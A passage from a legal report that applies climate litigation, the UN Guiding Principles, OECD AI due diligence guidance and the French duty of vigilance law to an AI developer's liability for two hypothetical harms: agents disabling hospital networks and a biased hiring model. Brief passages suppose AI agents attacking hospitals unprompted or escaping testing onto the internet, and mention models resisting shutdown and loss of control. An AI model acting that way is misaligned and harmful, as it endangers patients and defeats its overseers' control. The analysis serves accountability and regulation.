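The court added that the order might achieve nothing. About two-thirds of the customer emissions that Shell reported came from fuel it had bought from other producers and resold. Shell could have complied by reselling less, and other traders could have taken over the sales. The claimants had not shown that reducing Shell's resales would lower total emissions.

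In *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, Nollkaemper (2024) largely blames Milieudefensie's defeat on its decision to ask only for a percentage cut in emissions. The court had said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty of care, but it could not rule on them because Milieudefensie had not asked it to. Milieudefensie filed a second case in April 2026, asking for an end to drilling in new fields and for gradual cuts between 2030 and 2050.

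The first case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. As Shell explains on its website, the court reviews whether the lower court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. According to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), the court's independent legal advisers should deliver their opinion by the end of 2026, and the judges should rule in the first half of 2027. The opinion had not appeared by early December. Shell has cross-appealed, so the court may overturn the duty of care too.

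### The same reasoning applied to a frontier developer

The open standard would be easier to apply to case A than to Shell. The Dutch courts' standard test for hazards comes from a 1965 case about a man who fell through an open cellar hatch in a café. Courts consider how likely people are to be careless, how likely an accident is, how serious the injuries could be and how difficult it would be to take precautions. The Court of Appeal did not use this test against Shell because it thought global warming was too different from such hazards. A program that disables a hospital's computers is much more like an open hatch. The court could ask whether the developer should have taken specific precautions, such as requiring human approval before agents change anything on a hospital network.

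The right to life clearly covers deaths in hospital, but it might add little, because negligence law already protects people from physical injury. It would matter most where the developer could avoid liability under ordinary law, for example by arguing that it owed no duty to patients it had no dealings with, or that hackers were responsible for what they did with its model. A judge who took the right to life into account would have a reason to reject those arguments. The three factors from the Shell case also count against the developer in case A, because the danger is extreme, the developer created the model, and it can cut off customers who misuse it.

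Soft law would provide less support if the developer had never endorsed the UN Guiding Principles, but its own public commitments could provide similar support. For example, a court could ask why the company had not followed the safety framework that California requires it to publish.

English law has a parallel that does not depend on human rights. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued a British parent company over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The UK Supreme Court held that a parent may owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms if the parent has taken a large enough part in running the relevant activity. Its published claims to supervise subsidiaries can count as evidence. The court took a similar approach in *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021), about oil spills in Nigeria. Both rulings only allowed the claims to proceed. If an AI developer tells the public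 that it monitors every use of its model, claimants might use those statements against it in the same way.

Shell also argued that its customers, not Shell, were responsible for the emissions from the fuel they burned. The Court of Appeal disagreed because Shell could influence those emissions and would be answering only for its own conduct. A Paris court ruled in June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for its customers' emissions (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). The hypothetical developer has more influence over downstream use than an oil company does, because it can suspend an account within minutes, whereas Shell cannot take back petrol it has sold.

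A claim against the developer would have most trouble appealing to scientific consensus. Climate scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit for a given chance of staying below 1.5°C, and the dispute is about how to share out that total. AI has no accepted limit on how capable a model may be and no accepted probability of catastrophe, so there is no total to divide among developers. If a court could not derive one company's share from a well-supported global figure, it could hardly order a developer to halve a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

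Claimants could avoid this problem by asking for a specific precaution instead of a number, much as Milieudefensie's second case targets new oil and gas fields. Or they could sue for damages after harm has occurred, when the court would only have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It could hear evidence about what the developer knew, what other developers did and what a further safeguard would have cost.

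An order against a single developer might also be ineffective for the reason the court gave in Shell's case. If the developer had to withhold its model, customers might switch to a rival's. This objection applies less to orders to make a model safer, because most customers would have no reason to leave over a safeguard that protects hospitals. But the customers who did leave might be the most dangerous.

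### Judges or legislators

Shell argues that judges should not set emissions limits. Such limits involve a trade-off between climate protection, energy prices and security of supply, and Shell says that only a legislature can weigh these interests for everyone affected. The EU and the Netherlands had passed many climate laws without setting a percentage by which each company must cut its emissions. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell's lawyer said at the hearing that orders against "arbitrarily selected individual companies" lead to inconsistent outcomes and lack the coordination that regulation can offer.

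The Court of Appeal had already rejected this as a general objection. It found nothing in EU or Dutch legislation to suggest that companies complying with the climate statutes have no further duties, although judges must consider those statutes when deciding what else to require. Milieudefensie's lawyers, Fruytier and Cox (2026), add in *Notes of the Oral Arguments* that states can often barely regulate companies that operate in many countries and can relocate. They point out that Shell moved its headquarters from The Hague to London in 2022.

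Germany's Federal Court of Justice was much more sympathetic to the objection in March 2026, when it dismissed claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Three directors of an environmental group had calculated a "carbon budget" for each carmaker and wanted to stop both from selling new combustion-engine cars from November 2030. The court held that no individual company had such a budget (Knapp and More, 2026, *German Court Rejects Bid to Ban Mercedes and BMW's Fossil-Fuel Cars*). Both carmakers had complied with every climate statute that applied to them, according to the litigation database Climate Case Chart. The law firm Linklaters takes the rulings to mean that civil courts cannot demand more of companies that comply with existing emissions rules, although claims with a different structure might still succeed. ECCHR, a legal advocacy group in Berlin, criticises the court for treating EU limits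 on car fleets as a complete set of rules, because those limits are relative and do not cap total emissions.

German courts have been more open to claims about a specific danger. A Peruvian farmer sued the energy company RWE over the risk that a glacial lake would flood his home. Weil's *Climate litigation on the rise* explains that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm dismissed the claim but accepted that emitters may be liable for a concrete risk to a particular property if the owner can prove causation. Case A is closer to this kind of claim than to the one against the carmakers.

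Legislatures can also bar these claims altogether. New Zealand did so for climate change in August 2026, and Verfassungsblog (2026) describes its law as the first national one to rule out civil liability for climate harm comprehensively. A government that wanted to attract AI companies could protect them with a similar law.

Shell's objection is quite persuasive when a court has to choose a number, and more so for AI than for oil. AI models change so quickly that tests ordered by a trial judge could be out of date before the appeal. The objection is much weaker when victims seek damages after a disaster, because courts have long decided whether defendants took reasonable care without waiting for a statute. The position is less clear when a legislature has passed detailed AI rules and the developer has followed them. A Dutch court would probably treat compliance as relevant but not conclusive,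 while a German court might require nothing beyond the statute.

### When a state must regulate

Even if legislatures are the right bodies to set limits, human rights law sometimes forbids them to set none. The UN Human Rights Committee reads into the Covenant a duty to protect life from private threats. The European Convention also imposes this duty, and the European Court of Human Rights has developed it in detail.

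In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. That test is of little use against a danger to the public at large, but states must act much earlier when an activity is dangerous. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people living nearby, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The court found a violation of the right to life and held that states must have rules on the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, suited to the level of risk.

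Climate cases extended the duty to threats that are global and partly uncertain. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court held that the state must take preventive measures even if a danger is not certain to materialise, and upheld an order to cut national emissions by 25% by the end of 2020. The judges could set a figure because countries broadly agreed on what industrialised states had to achieve, and the government's own long-term targets implied a similar cut. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the Strasbourg court gave states little discretion over whether to commit to fighting climate change but a lot over how to do it.

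National courts continue to enforce these duties. In January 2026, a court in The Hague found that the Netherlands had violated the Convention in a case about the Caribbean island of Bonaire (EJIL: Talk!, *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation*, 2026). It ordered the government to set absolute emissions targets for the whole economy within 18 months. The government asked to suspend the order while it appealed, but in November the appeal court suspended it only for aviation and shipping (Dagblad010, *Hof*, 2026).

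### Extinction risk from AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that the same duty, which comes from the right to life, obliges states to regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They claim that this risk is greater than zero, although experts disagree about its size. They also argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and has spread from environmental law to any threat to human existence. They conclude that states cannot use scientific uncertainty about the likelihood of extinction as an excuse for inaction.

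Each part of this argument can be challenged, starting with the legal status of precaution. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it binding custom. States wrote precaution into a treaty on climate change, but they have not done so for extinction risk from AI.

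It is also uncertain whether the right to life covers a threat this speculative. The UN Human Rights Committee limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable threats. The Istanbul authorities had a report describing the explosion that later happened, but nobody can describe in such detail how AI would cause extinction. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war. The survey shows serious concern among experts, but it does not measure how likely such a catastrophe is.

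They answer that the scale of the harm makes up for a low or unknown probability. A one in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 8 million expected deaths, which would justify very expensive precautions. But if the chance is one in a million, the figure drops to 8,000. The case for a particular measure can therefore depend on a probability that experts cannot agree on. Regulation could also cause deaths by delaying medical advances, and states do not have to take measures that burden them disproportionately.

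Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes little about what governments must do. By analogy with *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a state could not ignore the risk, but it could choose among licensing, compulsory testing, reporting and other measures. Druzin and colleagues wrote after California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk, but California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which the United States could cite as evidence that it has begun to act. The argument is therefore much weaker against a government that has taken some measures, even inadequate ones, than against one that has taken none.

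The biggest limitation is that the duty falls on states and not on companies. Druzin and colleagues accept this, and it means a developer has to do only what its government requires. The United States government matters most here. It could not escape the duty by arguing that the Covenant does not protect people abroad, since extinction would kill Americans too. But individuals have no direct way to enforce the Covenant against it. A Dutch court could order the Dutch government to act, and that government could restrict sales of a dangerous model in the Netherlands, but it could not control how a company trains one in California.

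The Hague Court of Appeal's treatment of precaution makes it harder to fill this gap through indirect horizontal effect, where a judge would read the right to life, together with precaution, into the developer's own duty of care. The court accepted that uncertainty about an activity's consequences can justify intervention, which would help claimants in an AI case, but it refused to use precaution as a standard of conduct for a private party. Claimants would need to find that standard elsewhere, such as in industry practice or the developer's own safety framework.

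### Cases A and B

In case A, a Dutch organisation could sue before the disaster, as Milieudefensie did against Shell. The Hague District Court let Milieudefensie represent people living in the Netherlands, though not the whole world's population, so a claim on behalf of Dutch hospital patients would have a fair chance of being heard. The organisation would have to show that the developer was likely to breach its duty. Shell avoided an order on its own operations because it had a concrete plan and was following it. A developer with a detailed safety plan could use the same defence, unless the claimants showed that the plan was inadequate or that the developer was ignoring it.

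After the disaster, the families could claim damages, and the right to life would strengthen their argument that the developer owed them a duty. They would still have to prove fault and causation, and the developer would probably blame whoever misused the agents. In the Nigerian litigation, Shell similarly attributes most of the damage to oil theft by criminal gangs, according to Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*. That defence is weaker if a reasonable developer would have guarded against such criminal misuse.

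European families could also bring a claim against their own government if it had ignored warnings, as the Turkish authorities did. A state is less likely to run out of money than a company with €50 billion in assets. However, the Strasbourg court usually awards modest sums, which would fall far short of losses of €500 billion.

In case B, the right to equal treatment provides a fairly clear benchmark, which the Shell case lacked. The model should reject equally qualified applicants from different groups at the same rate. A court could order the developer to test for differences and correct them, without having to work out the developer's share of any global total. Because the claim would seek an order, not damages, an organisation could bring it without proving which rejected applicants would otherwise have got a job.

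The court would still have to decide how large a difference the developer may leave uncorrected. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring process is suspect if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. In case B, 48% of the disfavoured group get through, compared with 50% of other applicants. That ratio of 96% would easily pass the test, even though the model would deprive 20,000 people of a chance at a job.

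## International standards for companies, from the UN Guiding Principles to the OECD's AI guidance

The UN Guiding Principles and the OECD guidelines, which supported the Dutch judges' reasoning in the Shell case, describe what a responsible company does in far more detail than a constitutional right or a phrase like "reasonable care". In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published an AI version of its guidelines.

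### The UN Guiding Principles

Before the Guiding Principles, the UN's human rights experts tried a stricter approach, approving draft norms in 2003 that would have placed duties directly on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and the following year the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. The UN then appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to find an approach that governments and companies would accept. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the resulting 31 Guiding Principles in June 2011.

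The principles have three pillars: states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need better access to a remedy. The state's duty was already part of human rights law. The company's responsibility is not a legal duty, and according to the UN's commentary, liability remains largely a matter for national law. But the responsibility applies to companies of every size and covers all internationally recognised rights, even where national law requires less. An AI developer should therefore respect these rights even in a country without AI legislation.

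To meet this responsibility, a company needs a public policy commitment approved at its most senior level, a process of human rights due diligence, and a way to remedy harm that it causes or contributes to. Due diligence should begin early in a new product's development and continue for as long as the product is in use. A company may make it part of its ordinary risk management, but only if it considers risks to other people as well as to itself. In case A, the developer's finance department might count only the €50 billion that the company could lose, but under the UN principles the developer has to consider the full €500 billion and the deaths.

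According to the UN's commentary on the Guiding Principles, due diligence should help a company show in court that it took every reasonable step, but the company should not assume that this will fully absolve it of liability.

### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

A company's responsibility for a harm depends on how it is involved. If it causes the harm, it should stop and provide a remedy. If it contributes to harm by someone else, it should end its contribution, help remedy the damage, and use its leverage (its power to change the other party's behaviour) to reduce any remaining harm. If it is directly linked to the harm through a customer or supplier but did not contribute to it, it should try to use its leverage, but, as the Council of Europe explains, it does not have to provide the remedy itself.

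The OECD illustrates the difference with a company that sells worker-monitoring software that flags signs of discontent. A warehouse operator with a record of unlawful union busting buys the software and uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because it built a product whose intended use was likely to hurt people, left out adequate safeguards and chose a risky customer. In a second example, a university obtains the same software for a productivity study but uses it to secretly monitor its staff. The OECD does not regard the seller as having contributed to that harm, because the seller had no reason to expect the misuse.

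The hypothetical developer could be involved in case A in any of these ways. If a fault in the model led the agents to attack the hospitals without instructions, the developer arguably caused the harm. If criminals directed the agents and the developer had neglected safeguards against foreseeable misuse, it contributed to the harm. If it had taken sensible precautions but the criminals got around them, it might only be linked to the harm, and it would not be expected to compensate anyone under the principles.

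In case B the developer probably contributed, because employers used the model as intended and the bias came from the model. The OECD excludes minor or trivial contributions, but this test concerns the developer's part in bringing about the harm, which was large. A difference of two percentage points may mean little harm to each applicant, but that does not make the developer's contribution trivial. A developer that was at first only linked to the bias could also become a contributor if it learned of the problem and did nothing.

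### Severity and probability

Few companies can deal with every risk at once. Under *Guiding Principle 24* (reproduced in the Global NAPs archive), they should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. Severity depends on a harm's scale (its gravity), scope (the number of people affected) and irremediability (the difficulty of restoring those people to their earlier situation).

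Case A scores very high on scale and irremediability, since no payment can bring back a patient. Case B has a wide scope because 20,000 people lose a chance at a job, but the harm to each is less grave. The harm is also partly reversible, since employers could reconsider the applications if someone found the bias soon enough.

The UN's guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), calls severity "the predominant factor" in human rights risk and gives probability a limited role in deciding what to address first. Suppose case A would kill 5,000 people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. An analyst who multiplied these figures would get five expected deaths a year, and might decide that the bias in case B, which is certain to occur, was more urgent. Under the UN's approach, case A would normally come first, and probably still would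 if the chance were one in 100,000.

Prioritizing risks by severity suits catastrophic risk much better than the usual corporate practice of multiplying probability by cost. Taken literally, though, it would give priority to almost any disaster someone could imagine, however far-fetched. The OECD gives probability more weight, treating a risk's significance as a function of both likelihood and severity. It expects a developer facing one unlikely but very severe risk and another likely but milder one to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. This avoids prioritizing far-fetched scenarios, but it relies on the developer's own estimate of the probability, and a developer about to release a profitable model has a strong incentive to estimate low.

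The ranking matters less for a company as rich as the hypothetical developer. With €30 billion in turnover, it can pay for bias tests and hospital safeguards at the same time, so it could not credibly claim that one had to wait for the other.

### The OECD's guidance for AI

The OECD first issued its guidelines for multinational companies in 1976 and last revised them in 2023 (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). They cover human rights, the environment, bribery and consumer protection. The Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, published on 19 February 2026, applies the guidelines to AI and is voluntary for companies. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU support it, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026).

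The OECD divides companies into three groups. The first supplies inputs and includes investors, chip makers and firms that label data. The second designs, builds, deploys or operates AI systems and includes the hypothetical developer. The third uses AI in its business and includes the employers in case B. A company may belong to more than one group. Each group has its own responsibilities, so the employers could not leave everything to the developer.

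Due diligence has six steps, which companies should repeat and often carry out at the same time. For a model developer, the OECD suggests measures such as these:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management. The developer should give its board and senior managers responsibility for AI risks, set thresholds for how much risk it will tolerate, and let staff raise concerns safely.
2. Identify and assess harm. This includes foreseeable misuse, and the possibility that two AI systems which are harmless separately become dangerous when they interact. The developer should also flag high-risk sales and investigate them before approving them.
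3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm. The developer can have experts attack the model to find its weaknesses, protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft, release it in stages, check customers' identities and restrict dangerous uses. It should be able to switch the model off quickly.
4. Track the results, by measuring how the model performs in conditions similar to real use and looking for risks that earlier assessments missed.
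5. Communicate what it has found and done, including its main risks, how it ranked them and the results of its tests.
6. Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, when it has caused or contributed to harm. This could mean compensation, an apology or withdrawing the system.

Some of the suggestions are demanding. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one instead. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD considers it important for the developer to stop development and deployment responsibly until it can manage the risk. In case A, the developer would have to suspend the agents as soon as it detected the attack, even if this disrupted innocent customers.

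The step on communication has a weakness that matters in case B. Companies may withhold information that could endanger their competitive position, and the OECD makes an explicit exception for information investors need but not for information victims need. Elsewhere, it tells companies to give affected people all the information relevant to them about harm the company causes or contributes to. A developer could cite the first passage to keep its bias tests secret, while rejected applicants would cite the second.

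For each step, the OECD lists matching provisions in other frameworks, such as the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and South Korea's AI Basic Act. A developer that operates in many countries can use these lists to avoid repeating work, although the OECD warns that a matching provision may not be equivalent. The OECD found provisions on policies and management in 18 frameworks, but provisions on remedies for people harmed by companies in only seven, which do not include the EU AI Act.

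The OECD also suggests concentrating on "control points", the few companies in a supply chain that many others depend on. It lists developers of foundation models (general models that other companies build on) as possible examples. In case B, this would mean examining one developer carefully instead of expecting thousands of employers to test the same model. But the employers would have little leverage if the developer refused to cooperate. The OECD recognises that only a handful of companies make such models and that customers may be unable to leave.

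### Does the guidance name any risks?

Two organisations that represent outside interests at the OECD were disappointed with the guidance. In *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) describes it as "little more than a collection of broadly available information". TUAC objects to the OECD's "risk-agnostic" approach, which left out a detailed account of particular risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, also criticises the lack of detail on harms to people and the environment, and the failure to discuss repressive governments as users of AI. It still considers the guidance useful because it applies all six steps to AI and stresses consultation with affected people.

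The OECD's example of the warehouse operator is about the use of AI to undermine freedom of association, so the unions go too far when they say that the OECD fails to acknowledge this use. Another example concerns data labellers whose work with graphic images damages their mental health. The OECD's list of high-risk uses also includes software that sorts job applications, which covers case B.

The critics are right that the OECD rarely says how much a company has to do about any particular risk. It tells developers to set their own risk thresholds without suggesting where to set them. A developer could complete all six steps and still decide that a two-point difference in rejection rates was acceptable. A court using the guidance to define reasonable care would have much the same difficulty as the judges in the Shell case, who could not settle on a figure. Abelson and Bijelic wrote that the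 OECD would launch an online tool later in 2026 with examples of specific uses, which could supply some of the missing detail.

The guidance covers catastrophic misuse. Its list of high-risk uses includes those that pose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example by making weapons easier to develop. It also includes uses in critical infrastructure that could endanger health and safety, which comes close to case A. The OECD does not discuss loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, as a separate risk. Several of its measures, such as the ability to deactivate a system, would still help prevent this, and it accepts that in extreme cases recovery may be impossible. But it gives no advice on how to test whether a model would resist being switched off, or on which results should prevent its release.

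### Complaints to National Contact Points

The OECD guidelines have a complaints system, which the UN principles lack. Each government that adheres to the guidelines must set up a National Contact Point, usually a small office in a ministry. According to the OECD, any person or organisation can complain to the contact point in a country where a company is based or operates, even about the company's conduct elsewhere. The contact point offers mediation and publishes a final statement, which may contain recommendations. It cannot order a company to pay compensation or change a product.

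In 2013 Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to the UK contact point about Gamma International, a company associated with the surveillance program FinFisher, alleging that Bahrain had used the program against activists. The contact point could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, so it did not uphold that part of the complaint. In a statement published in 2015, it did find that Gamma lacked a human rights policy and adequate due diligence, and it recommended that the company introduce them. In a follow-up statement in 2016, it reported no evidence that Gamma had done so.

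The outcome reflects the contact point's lack of power to compel evidence. It can easily check whether a company has published a policy, but it can seldom prove what a customer did with the product. Rejected applicants in case B would face the same problem if the developer refused to share its test results. The US contact point has traditionally offered mediation without deciding whether a company broke the guidelines, so complainants might do better in a European country where the developer operates. For families in case A, who need compensation, the main benefit might be a public finding about the developer's due diligence that they could cite in a negligence claim.

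### What developers have published

Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon have all published human rights statements that refer to the UN Guiding Principles. The statements cover each company's whole business, from the treatment of factory workers to users' privacy, and are not specific to frontier models. Such a statement could still matter in court, as Shell's endorsement of the principles did.

Published impact assessments have been much narrower. In 2019 Google released a summary of an assessment by the consultancy BSR, which considered the privacy and surveillance risks of a tool for recognising celebrities in videos. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, published BSR's assessment of the company's role in Myanmar, after others had documented the use of its platform to incite violence against the Rohingya minority. Neither assessment dealt with a general-purpose model, and the Myanmar one came too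 late to prevent the harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic are better known for documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a set of principles for training its Claude models, drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These principles may well make a model's answers respect rights more, but they do not commit the company to consult or compensate the people its business affects. Developers' safety frameworks also leave a gap, because they concentrate on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Case A would therefore fall mainly under a developer's safety framework and case B under its human rights policy, if it has one, and different staff would apply different tests to each.

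Even a company with a detailed policy may not know what its customers are doing. In May 2025 Microsoft said that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services in September. It said that the newspaper had provided information it could not have obtained itself, partly because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft had considerable leverage over the unit but used it only after journalists had discovered the problem. In both case A and case B, a frontier developer that promises not to read its customers' data could face the same conflict between privacy and due diligence.

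### Measuring a model's effect on rights

Developers could learn about some harms by testing the model itself. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) turns the UN principles into a method for doing this. An evaluator chooses a task in which the model could affect rights, measures how often and how badly it goes wrong, and then judges the risk to each right. The method does not measure irremediability, because that depends on whether the people using the model can correct its mistakes.

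The researchers tried the method on news headlines. During a 2024 presidential debate, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers had five models write headlines for articles about this from 14 news outlets, using 12 versions of the instructions. About 53% of the headlines explicitly corrected the claim, 28% cast doubt on it indirectly and 18.5% did neither. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, failing to correct the claim in 13.8% of its headlines, while Llama 4 Maverick failed in 24.8%. However, Claude's uncorrected headlines were the most likely to mention the ethnicity of the people Trump had accused.

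These figures are rough. The researchers classified most headlines by searching for keywords, which matched human judgement only 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. One headline they cite as failing to correct the claim does not repeat it at all, and only reports a mayor's comments on a growing Haitian population. The study also covers only one false claim, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Its main contribution is to show that evaluators can turn a broad right, in this case access to information, into something they can count.

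The same approach would work better in case B, where the harm is easier to define. The developer could submit fictitious applications of equal quality from both groups and compare the rejection rates. With about 10,000 applications from each group, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 50% and 52% by the usual statistical standard. A company that runs its own model could do this at little expense. Case A is much harder to measure, because a model may behave well in thousands of simulated hospital networks and still fail when a skilled attacker finds a new method.

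*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* tests whether models can reason about human rights law. This matters because the OECD suggests that companies use AI in their own due diligence, for example to scan news reports for early signs of harm. The researchers wrote scenarios about the right to water, such as a settlement whose residents must walk for hours to reach contaminated sources. They asked four models which obligation someone had breached, which rules applied, how to rank those rules and which remedies would be suitable. In May 2026, Gemini 3 got 58% of the answers right, GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.7 51% and the much smaller Qwen 3.5-9B 34%.

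This was a small pilot, and the scores for remedies are especially doubtful. Two people who rated a sample of the models' proposals agreed only slightly more often than chance on which were good enough. Three of the scenarios had no expert review. The results give companies a reason to have a person check any AI-written human rights assessment. They don't measure whether a model harms people, because a model that answers every question about discrimination law correctly could still discriminate against job applicants.

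### Two treaties

Governments have also tried to supplement these standards with binding rules. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiating a treaty on business and human rights. The United States and the Council's EU members voted against. A 2023 draft would require states to make companies carry out human rights due diligence and to hold them liable for abuses. States were still negotiating the text at their eleventh session in October 2025. If completed, the treaty would bind companies only through the national laws of states that join. A US developer could face those laws where it does business abroad, but not at home unless the United States joined.

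The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe. The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, which had not happened by the end of 2025. The United States signed it in September 2024 but has not ratified it.

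The rules on private companies were among the most disputed parts of the negotiations. Each country must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from all other companies, and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". If a public hospital in case A had hired a contractor to run the agents, the convention would cover the contractor's work for the hospital. Whether the main obligations applied to the private employers in case B would depend on each country's declaration.

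The convention also does not cover research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model largely outside the convention's scope. But if the developer tested agents on the open internet and they escaped into hospital networks, the convention should cover that testing.

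The Council of Europe has a voluntary method, HUDERIA, for public and private bodies to assess the effects of AI on rights. In a separate 2016 recommendation, the Council called on member states to encourage companies to carry out human rights due diligence and, where appropriate, to require it. France required it of its largest companies the following year.

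## The French duty of vigilance law and its first judgments

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than a thousand people, many of whom made clothes for international brands. That November, French members of parliament introduced a bill to make large companies prevent such disasters. They replaced it in 2015 with a more precise version, which the Senate rejected twice before the National Assembly passed it in February 2017. The duty of vigilance law requires the companies it covers to carry out human rights due diligence, and lets people they harm sue them if they don't.

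### Who the law covers and what it requires

The law covers companies with their registered office in France that employ at least 5,000 people in France or at least 10,000 worldwide. Employees of subsidiaries count, and a company must reach the threshold at the end of two consecutive financial years. The law has no revenue threshold, which makes it a poor fit for AI developers. TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas group, has nearly 103,000 employees. The hypothetical developer has 6,000, but its annual revenue averages €5 million per employee.

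Under *LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017), a covered company must write, publish and effectively carry out a vigilance plan. The plan must contain reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, to people's health and safety, and to the environment. It has five parts:

1. a risk mapping, which identifies, analyses and ranks the risks
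2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers in light of the risk mapping
3. suitable measures to reduce risks or prevent serious harm
4. a system for receiving warnings about risks, which the company sets up in consultation with its trade unions
5. a system for monitoring the measures and assessing whether they work.

The plan has to cover the company's own activities, those of the companies it controls, and those of subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established commercial relationship. For an AI developer, this would clearly include the contractors who label its training data. The law does not mention customers, and the main dispute in the TotalEnergies case was whether a plan must cover what they do with a product.

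Parliament deliberately left much of the law vague. The law does not list the rights it protects, because its drafters thought France's international commitments already defined them well enough. It lets the government add detail by decree, but Wolters Kluwer's *(Beyond) cosmetic compliance* notes that no government has done so. The duty is an obligation of means.

### Enforcement without fines

No regulator checks the plans. Anyone with a sufficient interest, such as a union or a campaign group, can send a company formal notice that it is breaking the law. If the company does not comply within three months, they can ask a court to order compliance, and the court may add a penalty payment for each day of delay. Since a reform in December 2021, the Paris Court of Justice has heard all these cases, so its judges can build up expertise that an ordinary local court would lack.

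People who have suffered harm can also claim damages under the ordinary French rules on fault. A company that breaches its duties must compensate them for the harm it would have prevented by complying. These claims do not require formal notice.

Parliament had also included fines of up to €30 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out on 23 March 2017, four days before the law was promulgated. DG Trésor's *New law on the duty of vigilance of parent companies* (2017) explains that the Council applied the principle that lawmakers must define an offence clearly before anyone can be punished for it. The Council found the reference to "human rights" and "fundamental freedoms" too broad and indeterminate, particularly because the law covered so many companies and activities.

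The Council left the duties intact, so a phrase too vague to support a fine still determines whether a company has to pay damages. Wolters Kluwer points out this oddity, but it has some logic, because a fine punishes a company whether or not anyone has been hurt, whereas a claimant seeking damages also has to prove a loss and its cause. To fine AI developers under a similar law, a legislature would probably need to specify the tests or safeguards it expected.

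The Council also held that a company is liable for damages only if there is a direct causal link between its breach and the harm, and that the law does not make it answer for the faults of its subsidiaries or suppliers. A claimant therefore has to show that the parent company's own poor vigilance led to the injury. This looked very difficult when the parent was in Paris and the injury had happened in a factory thousands of kilometres away.

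### La Poste and the risk mapping

La Poste, the state-owned postal group, was the first company to lose a case on the substance of its plan. The union SUD PTT sued it after undocumented migrants were found to have worked for subcontractors of its parcel subsidiaries. In December 2023, the Paris court found the plan inadequate, largely because its risk mapping was too general to show which activities created the risks or how serious those risks were.

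The court ordered La Poste to produce a proper risk mapping, check subcontractors according to the specific risks this identified, consult the unions about the warning system, and publish a genuine system for monitoring its measures. But it refused to dictate particular measures against illegal work and set no penalty payment. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in June 2025.

*The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, says that the two La Poste rulings made risk mapping the foundation of the plan, because a company cannot assess, reduce or monitor a risk it has not identified. To meet this standard, a frontier developer would need to do more than list "misuse" as a risk. For example, it would need to distinguish a customer who uses the model to draft emails from one who gives agents control of a hospital network, and explain which use could do more damage.

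### Yves Rocher's factory in Turkey

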